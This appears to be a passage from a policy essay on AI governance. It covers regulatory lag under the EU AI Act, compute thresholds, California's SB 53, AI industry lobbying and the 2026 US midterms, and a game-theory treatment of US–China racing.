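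Anthropic's trust is supposed to check the founders, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would give Anthropic's staff an unusual amount of formal power.

Employees can have power over a company without formal votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed him left. The staff had this power because OpenAI needed them and they could easily find other jobs. But Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If the plan works, Anthropic's researchers may keep their shares but lose the leverage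 of threatening to leave, because the company would need them less.

### Whether cheap AI strengthens individuals

Individuals can use AI too, though the arguments about lost leverage mostly treat it as something that states and companies use. It often costs them $20 a month or less, and it can give them skills they would otherwise have to pay for. In 2025, according to press reports, an American used Claude to find duplicate charges in a dead relative's $195,000 hospital bill, and the hospital cut the bill to $33,000. One case does not show how often this works, but people without lawyers or accountants have the most to gain.

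There is better evidence that AI helps less skilled people catch up. Economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced gained little.

AI can make workers more capable without giving them more power. If novices with AI can do almost as well as experts, an employer can replace an expert more easily, and the expert loses leverage. The novices may not gain any, since there are many of them. A self-employed person who uses AI to do the work of five people keeps more of the benefit than an employee would, at least until competitors do the same.

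Cheap AI also makes individuals more dangerous. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, which would once have taken a team. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute have since shown that publicly available models can carry out much of a simulated attack on a company at low cost.

A person who can break into a hospital's computers has gained a kind of coercive power, but this does not make governments represent citizens better. It may make them represent citizens worse, by giving officials a reason to monitor how everyone uses AI. Open-weight models make such monitoring harder and protect law-abiding users from losing access, but the same release can help blackmailers as well as journalists.

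Power is relative, and this is the bigger difficulty for the optimistic case. Someone who spends $240 a year on AI may use the same model as a company that spends $240 million, but the company can run a million times as much of it. The company may also get access to a better model, as Anthropic's selected partners did with Mythos Preview. Individuals therefore gain most in disputes that a single good answer can settle, such as one over a hospital bill, and least where the side that does more work wins, as in a long lawsuit or a search of millions of messages.

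### The power of voters

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and pensioners are the best evidence that this matters. They pay little tax on wages and rarely serve in armies, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them and seldom dare to cut their pensions. The incentives Drago and Laine describe would predict that governments neglect them. Their argument can partly explain why governments don't, because workers expect to grow old and so support pensions too. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and a party that ignores them risks losing office.

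Voters can also withhold what AI companies need. On the day of the 2026 midterm elections, voters in ten American states voted on 41 ballot measures about data centres. Herbst reports that, with most results in, the industry had won only one of them.

Alaska's voters have preserved an income that does not come from work, but they have not been able to guarantee its size. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and voters chose a candidate who had promised a full dividend. Legislators have still paid less than the original formula would provide in most years since.

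All of this depends on governments obeying election results. Kulveit and colleagues would say that voting, too, rests partly on the implicit kind of control. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI loyal to the president would remove that need. Voters are therefore in a strong position to demand laws about AI as long as governments need people to carry out their orders, and how long that lasts may depend on how quickly legislatures act.

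## Why lawmaking is slower than AI development

Voters who want a law about AI usually have to wait years for it. Regulatory lag is the time from when a capability or harm appears until a rule that addresses it is enforced. In that time, someone notices a problem, people with enough power agree that it matters, officials draft a rule, a legislature passes it, companies and regulators prepare for it, and a regulator enforces it.

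A law can get stuck at any of these stages. By June 2019, journalists had noticed "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones. EU lawmakers agreed to ban them only in 2026, after Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced large numbers of such images around the new year. The remaining stages took less than a year, and the ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. It took most of those seven and a half years to agree that the problem mattered, so faster drafting would have saved little time.

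### Collingridge's dilemma

Lawmakers have a legitimate reason to hesitate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and people have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

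Governments can make the mistake of restricting a technology too much or too little, and Chesterman gives an example of each. The United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001 and fell behind other countries. Governments mostly left social media alone for two decades and are now struggling with the harms.

The second half of the dilemma applies more to the things around an AI model than to the model itself. These include the data centres, the software that customers have built on the model, and the jobs that employers have already cut. A model is much easier to replace than a road or a power station, and companies replace theirs every few months. A government that waits a year can still regulate next year's models, but it cannot recall weights that a company has published in the meantime.

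Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he expected to keep failing.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, although GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020.

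EU member states added some clauses on general-purpose AI in 2022, but left most of the details for later. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, ChatGPT and similar models then led lawmakers to add rules for the models themselves, alongside the rules for their uses.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Frontier systems of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 (2020) |
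| December 2022 | Member states agree on their position | ChatGPT, released six days earlier |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for makers of general-purpose models | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal | Google's first Gemini models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) |
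| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines | Grok 4 (July 2025), GPT-5 (five days later) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model rules | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification applies, and older systems must mark AI-generated content | Gemini 4 (October and November 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses apply, 16 months later than planned | |
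| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply, a year later than planned | |

The model rules took about 44 months from ChatGPT's release to the start of enforcement. This time divides roughly as follows:

| Stage | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and agreeing | Parliament's position | 6½ months |
| Drafting and bargaining | The deal of December 2023 | 6 months |
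| Passing | Entry into force | 8 months |
| Preparing | The duties apply | 12 months |
| Waiting for enforcement | The Commission's powers begin | 12 months |

More than half of the lag between ChatGPT's release and enforceable rules came after the EU's AI Act was already in force, so politicians' difficulty keeping up with technology explains less than half of it. Lawmakers agreed on rules about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick for 27 countries and a parliament. They gave companies a year after the Act came into force to prepare for their duties, and another year before anyone could fine them. These delays had good reasons, since companies had to learn what the rules meant and the Commission had to hire people to enforce them.

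The rules for high-risk uses have taken longer, and most of that delay has also come during preparation. These rules set general goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and rely on technical standards to turn them into tests a company can run. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published a single standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

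Without standards, companies would have had no agreed way to meet their duties. The EU therefore postponed the duties through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which industry had also lobbied for. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 (Heuking, 2026). Member states adopted it on 29 June and the EU published it on 24 July, at what the law firm Garrigues calls the very last minute. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun.

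The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to postpone part of a law that had taken 39 months to pass. Changing some dates is much easier than writing a new law, but the speed suggests that the EU's procedures allow lawmakers to act quickly when they fear a deadline.

As a result, the Act's bans and its rules for AI models applied in December 2026, but a job applicant whom a program had wrongly rejected still had to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

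### The enforcers

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) said the powers that took effect on 2 August made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. This is fair on paper, since the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate it, and restrict its sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, with annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, 3% would be about $2 billion.

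The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hiring more people would take money and time but wouldn't require a new law.

The powers may also extend to models that companies do not release, which were behind some of the most worrying incidents of 2026. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company cannot assume the Act exempts a model just because the public cannot use it. If the Commission and the courts agree, Europe would have a legal way to obtain information that American officials get mostly through voluntary agreements, although the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists.

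### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Lawmakers had good reasons to use a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, notes that a company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and only well-funded companies reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose 10<sup>25</sup> to cover models that matched the most advanced ones of the time. By common estimates, GPT-4 had used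 about twice that much compute.

The trouble is that the frontier keeps moving. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

frontier compute = starting compute × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the frontier had been exactly at the threshold when lawmakers made their deal in December 2023, fivefold annual growth would put it at 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 times the threshold in December 2026. Fivefold is also the current estimate in *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold, which would put the frontier at 64 to 216 times the threshold.

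The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 50 times the threshold. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and many companies keep such figures secret, so the largest runs of late 2026 were probably bigger.

At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every 17 months. Growth could slow because part of it comes from longer training runs. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), and a tenfold increase would take 22 months. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips.

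The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Even that would not help for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. With 30 models, the Commission's unit of 36 people would have roughly one person per model.

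The threshold also misses models that matter, for several reasons.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months. If that rate holds, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023 with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the threshold. By outside estimates, DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match leading American systems in January 2025.

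Reasoning models get some of their ability from computation they use after training, while answering a question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the threshold may miss this computation unless regulators stretch the Act's wording quite far.

Specialised models can be dangerous without being large. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place ESM3 in the systemic-risk group, because the Act lets it designate individual models below the threshold.

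The threshold is thus too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch every model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Raising it would reduce the regulator's work but miss more small but capable models, while lowering it would do the opposite. Erben and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on what regulators want the threshold for, which the Act does not settle.

The Commission can update the threshold without a new Act, so this delay does not come from a legislature. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans the next month. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold tenfold would offset about 17 months of growth at current rates,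 and the Commission had already been deciding whether to do it for around eight months. Its caution is understandable, because companies plan training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply, but the flexibility that lawmakers built into the rule has no effect unless the Commission uses it.

### Whether each advance makes governing harder

In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI's rapid evolution makes the problems of governing it "progressively harder" to solve, and that governments might never catch up. They expected the AI Act to apply in full only from 2026, when "AI models will have advanced beyond recognition". They were right about the models, but the Act will not apply in full until August 2028.

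The compute threshold supports their argument, because each improvement in algorithms made training compute a worse guide to what a model can do, and reasoning models weakened that link further. Erben and colleagues admit they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

But advances in AI can also shorten the early stages of lawmaking. ChatGPT did more than any expert report to persuade European lawmakers that general-purpose models needed their own rules, and they agreed on those rules within about a year. Grok's images had a similar effect on the ban on nudification. An advance that everyone can see makes politicians more willing to write new rules, even as it makes existing ones less suitable. On this view, the dangerous advances are those that stay inside a company, because politicians don't see them and so aren't prompted to act.

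Governments also do not need a new rule for every advance. Older laws often cover a harm without specifying the technology that causes it, so regulators can apply them at once. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in a primary election. Eighteen days later, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, ruled that a 1991 law against unwanted calls with an "artificial" voice covers AI-generated voices.

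Italy's data protection authority also acted quickly. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it used privacy rules that had applied since 2018 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

The AI Act's ban on manipulating people in harmful ways is technology-neutral, so it needs no update when models get larger. The Act also sets a compute threshold, which CERRE regards as a significant departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. That threshold was out of date before the Commission could enforce it.

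However, rules about outcomes are slow to put into practice. "Appropriate accuracy" will still make sense in twenty years, but three and a half years after the Commission asked for standards, companies still lacked most of the detail they needed to comply with it. A rule that sets a number is clear from the first day but soon goes out of date. Lawmakers can choose whether the delay comes before companies know how to comply or later, when the rule needs updating, but they have trouble avoiding it altogether.

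Existing law also mostly works after someone has been hurt. That is acceptable for a fake phone call, since a regulator can punish the caller and deter others. Punishment would do little good after an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped design.

### California's 2025 law

California shows that a legislature can act on frontier AI within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might have given the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. The legislature passed a less strict bill, SB 53, that September. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

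The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these risks mainly by their outcome, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also summarize for the state the risks they see in using their own models internally. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, although it comes from the companies themselves.

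Senate Bill 53 was quick partly because it requires less than the European Act. It lets companies write their own safety plans, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with potential EU fines of about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. California also needed two attempts. The process took almost two years from the introduction of the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which is still about half the time between ChatGPT's release and the enforcement of the EU's model rules.

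Grok 3 had already passed the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in February 2025. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

China was faster than either. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, but its regulators did not need the approval of an elected parliament.

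These examples count against the claim that governments cannot make relevant rules in time. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) gives another. When Amodei called for outside evaluators and coordination on safety in September 2026, the EU had made much of what he wanted into law a year earlier. But the quickest measures were narrow or weak, or relied on a government that faced little opposition. No democracy has yet passed a demanding law on frontier AI and enforced it within a year or two of the problem that prompted it.

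### The case for waiting

The AI Act is a good argument for slow lawmaking. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a year, the Act would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act at that point, so they could add such rules.

A hasty law can also last a long time. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer crime law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. The Supreme Court did not substantially narrow the law until 2021.

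A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now, with a 50% chance of getting it right. A good rule would prevent harm worth 10 during the next year. A bad one would prevent nothing and cost 4 a year until someone repealed it. If the legislature waits a year, it will know enough to write the good rule, and it could add the good rule then even if it had already passed a bad one. The value of acting now is:

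0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 × years until repeal

If the legislature can repeal a bad rule after one year, acting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If repeal takes five years, acting now is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and waiting is better. Acting and waiting are equally good if repeal takes two and a half years. As Collingridge argued, how quickly a government can correct its mistakes therefore matters as much as how quickly it can act.

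This calculation may make waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that lawmakers will use the year to learn. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU did not. She considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus mostly delayed them without fixing them. If she is right, Europeans will have gone without protections during the delay and will end up with much the same rules. Supporters of the high-risk rules would dispute that they are excessive, but they have no more reason than she does to welcome a delay that doesn't improve them.

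Another assumption in the example is that harm stops when the good rule arrives. A company can retrain a biased hiring program, and a court can compensate the people the program rejected, so waiting a year for a better rule may be reasonable. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a weapon, a better rule a year later will not undo the release. The Omnibus roughly followed this distinction, whether or not its drafters intended to. It postponed the duties for hiring software and similar uses but did not change the date when enforcement against frontier companies begins.

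## Company influence and rivalry with China as obstacles to regulation

The EU was slow to regulate AI, and the US federal government has mostly decided not to. The US government can act quickly on AI when it wants to, as it did with its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took effect the day it arrived. According to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

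More staff and faster procedures help a government that is trying to keep up, but not one that has chosen not to act. That choice can be reasonable, since a hasty law may do more harm than a year's delay. Critics suspect that governments instead hold back because companies have too much influence over officials and because officials fear that any rule would help China.

### Lobbying, campaign money and expertise

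Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Both figures cover everyone with an interest in AI, including people who want stricter rules.

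The frontier companies spend less on lobbying than older technology companies, but their spending is growing fast. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic $3.1 million. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, while Meta spent $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO found that by the third quarter OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together were spending about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

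These sums are trivial for the companies. At its first-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $6.4 million a year, or about 0.01% of its annualised revenue. The growth suggests that companies care more about Washington than before, but the amounts are a poor measure of what they get for the money. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* puts the 2025 spending of eight large technology companies at $71 million and concludes that it was effective. The effect is hard to establish because the Trump administration was inclined to deregulate anyway. Anthropic's lobbying grew more than fourfold in 2025, yet a few months later the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

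AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center warns that this money drowns out ordinary voters. But the total includes donors with opposing goals, since some of the money came from Anthropic, which favours stronger regulation.

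People also move between companies and government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at his firm are among the directors of the political group Innovation Council Action. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Without hiring from the industry, a government would struggle to find people who understand frontier models, but an official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to offend it.

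Legislators rely on companies for ideas as well as staff. OpenAI has published its own blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint presents its duties as a simple list, although some of them, such as outside audits and tests for severe risks, cannot work until other groundwork is done. If Congress copied the list without laying that groundwork, companies might have legal duties that nobody could check, roughly as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk uses.

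The clearest case of a company changing a bill is Anthropic's influence on SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company objected to a planned new state agency and to letting the attorney general sue developers over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. In August legislators dropped the agency and largely limited such lawsuits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

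Whether this was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, depends on whether the amendments improved the bill. Anthropic argued plausibly that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe safety practices, but the change also reduced its own legal risk. Few people outside the companies could judge the argument, which gave Anthropic more influence than one would expect from its lobbying budget. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after the changes, and it failed.

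### Bremmer's fusion thesis

In a 2025 essay that he summarised for GZERO Media, Bremmer argued that company power and state power are fusing. He had once described Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as techno-utopians who wanted to escape the state, but he wrote that they were now trying to capture it. His reasons were that frontier technologies cannot grow without state support and that great-power competition has raised the rewards of controlling public institutions.

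Bremmer feared a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a small technology elite. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority to remove civil servants and gather government data while still running his companies. Bremmer thought the United States and China were starting to converge on concentrated, unaccountable power, even though companies were steering the state in the United States and the reverse was true in China.

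Musk and Trump fell out within weeks of the essay. The National (2026) observed that the White House, despite its talk of deregulation, had not hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic. These events count against the fusion thesis if fusion means that companies control the state. They fit better if it means that officials and favoured companies help each other at everyone else's expense, since OpenAI got its Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. But in that case the companies are partners of one administration, which can drop them or lose an election.

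Others think the industry's political influence is weak. Sam Altman himself said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The midterm elections a few weeks later were the best test of that influence so far.

### The midterms of November 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The industry's largest campaign network, Leading the Future, was nonetheless pushing for light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

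Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising so much money that politicians are afraid to oppose it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how this went wrong in a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, while a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the AI groups largely avoided close races, and as of late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

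Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts the groups and their results as follows.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
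| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money politically toxic | All 11 of their targets lost |

Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million through super PACs in 2026, while the industry side spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures. These figures contradict the claim of one campaigner, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

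Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, so the count of "three competitive losses" depends on how one defines "competitive". The network spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Party affiliation explains most of the results, so they are weak evidence that voters punished the industry's candidates. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Republicans backed by Leading the Future mostly lost close races, as did those backed by Public First. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, the industry-backed Democrat beat the Republican backed by the safety group. The result for Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is harder to explain by the national swing,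 but it is only one case.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The exit poll probably overstates the effect, because people often call an issue important when a pollster names it, and few of them would have switched parties over it. The industry lost nearly all the ballot measures, which are better evidence because they dealt only with data centres.

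The midterms hurt the AI industry mainly by weakening its ability to threaten politicians. A campaign fund can change how politicians vote without spending anything if they believe it could end their careers. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, makes this point about the cryptocurrency groups, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less as well. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

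The elections were a much weaker test of lobbying and personal access. The industry got its most useful decisions from the White House, which did not need legislators' votes to make them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills, and the companies' executives still have access to him. The midterms are therefore evidence against the idea that a technology elite has captured the American state as a whole, but they are consistent with a narrower version of Bremmer's thesis, in which a few companies have unusual influence over one president.

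### When speed is the best choice

Rivalry with China could hold back even a government that no company had ever lobbied. A simple game shows why. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint, which slows the development of frontier AI to make it safer, and speed. Three assumptions give the payoffs:

- If both choose restraint, each gets 10.
- A country that speeds while the other holds back gains a lead worth 5, and the other loses 5.
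- Each country that speeds raises the risk of an accident, which costs both of them 2 on average.

The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China chooses restraint | China chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **US chooses restraint** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **US chooses speed** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 13 from speed and 10 from restraint. If China chooses speed, the United States gets 6 from speed and 3 from restraint. China faces the same payoffs, so speed is better for each country whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries choose speed and get 6, although both would prefer the 10 from joint restraint.

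The result depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the value of a lead and *c* the expected accident cost that a country adds, for itself, by speeding. In either column, switching from restraint to speed changes a country's payoff by *a* − *c*. Speed is the best choice when:

*a* > *c*

Fear of accidents can reverse this. If each country expects its own speeding to reduce both countries' payoffs by 6 instead of 2, speeding alone brings 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, which is less than the 10 from joint restraint. If the other country speeds, restraint brings −1 and speeding brings −2. Restraint is therefore best whatever the other country does, so neither government needs a treaty to choose it.

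However, both governments must fear an accident for both to hold back. If the United States rates the harm from an accident at 6 and China still rates it at 2, the United States holds back while China speeds up and takes the lead. A worried government therefore has a reason to hide its worry.

Verification works differently. Suppose the two countries agree on restraint, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat before it gains a lead. Once caught, the cheat faces a rival that speeds too, and both get 6. With the original numbers, cheating is worth on average:

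13(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 13 − 7*q*

This falls below 10 once *q* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, so the inspectors do not have to be perfect. But an agreement still needs trust at the start, because a country that expects the other to cheat and get away with it does better by speeding. The real detection rate might be low, because inspectors can count chips and data centres more easily than they can see better algorithms.

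The payoffs are invented, and people disagree most about *a*, the value of a lead. In Cotra's scenario, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and *a* would be enormous. If followers keep catching up within months, as they have so far, *a* is much smaller, and a government that races accepts extra risk for a short-lived advantage. Officials act on what they believe a lead is worth, so exaggerated claims about a decisive lead can be enough to start a race.

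The game is also a poor guide to most of the rules that legislators propose, because it compares speed with a real slowdown. A duty to report break-ins hardly slows research. A 30-day test before release delays sales by a month, but the developer can spend that month working on its next model. People who use the China argument against every rule treat all regulation as restraint in the table's sense. Leading the Future's backers also make this argument, so company influence and rivalry are not entirely separate causes. An official who is inclined to accept the industry's advice can give China as the reason.

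### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

American AI policy since 2025 has mostly favoured speed. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In July the US federal government titled its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) "Winning the Race".

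That December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and AI models. In their declaration, the signatories called for "trustworthy" systems as well as prosperity. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the founding summit but did not sign then. In June 2026 the US announced plans to expand the project. The US uses Pax Silica and its chip controls to keep the American side ahead, without asking anyone to slow down.

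China's leaders talk more about cooperation. China signed the Paris declaration. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. In September 2025 a Chinese safety framework warned that people could lose control of AI systems.

China has also prioritized speed at home. In August 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and similar tools to reach more than 70% use in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China requires security assessments of models before public release, but these mostly concern content and do not limit how capable a model may become. Because Li's proposals would also give China a larger role in writing international rules, they don't show how much restraint Beijing would accept in practice.

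Both governments are therefore mostly in the table's bottom right cell. A small precedent for something better came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, which had no inspectors, was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand that decision to AI and neither gave up a lead.

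The companies are in a similar position to the governments. Amodei had just called for a slowdown when he signed a safety pledge at the White House in September 2026, but after signing he said the aim was to win the race "and win safely".

### Attempts to override state AI laws

While Congress waited, states passed their own AI laws. The industry has mainly asked Washington for a federal law that overrides them. Companies reasonably object that complying with fifty different sets of rules is expensive when they sell the same model in every state. But overriding state laws without a federal replacement would leave the issues they covered unregulated.

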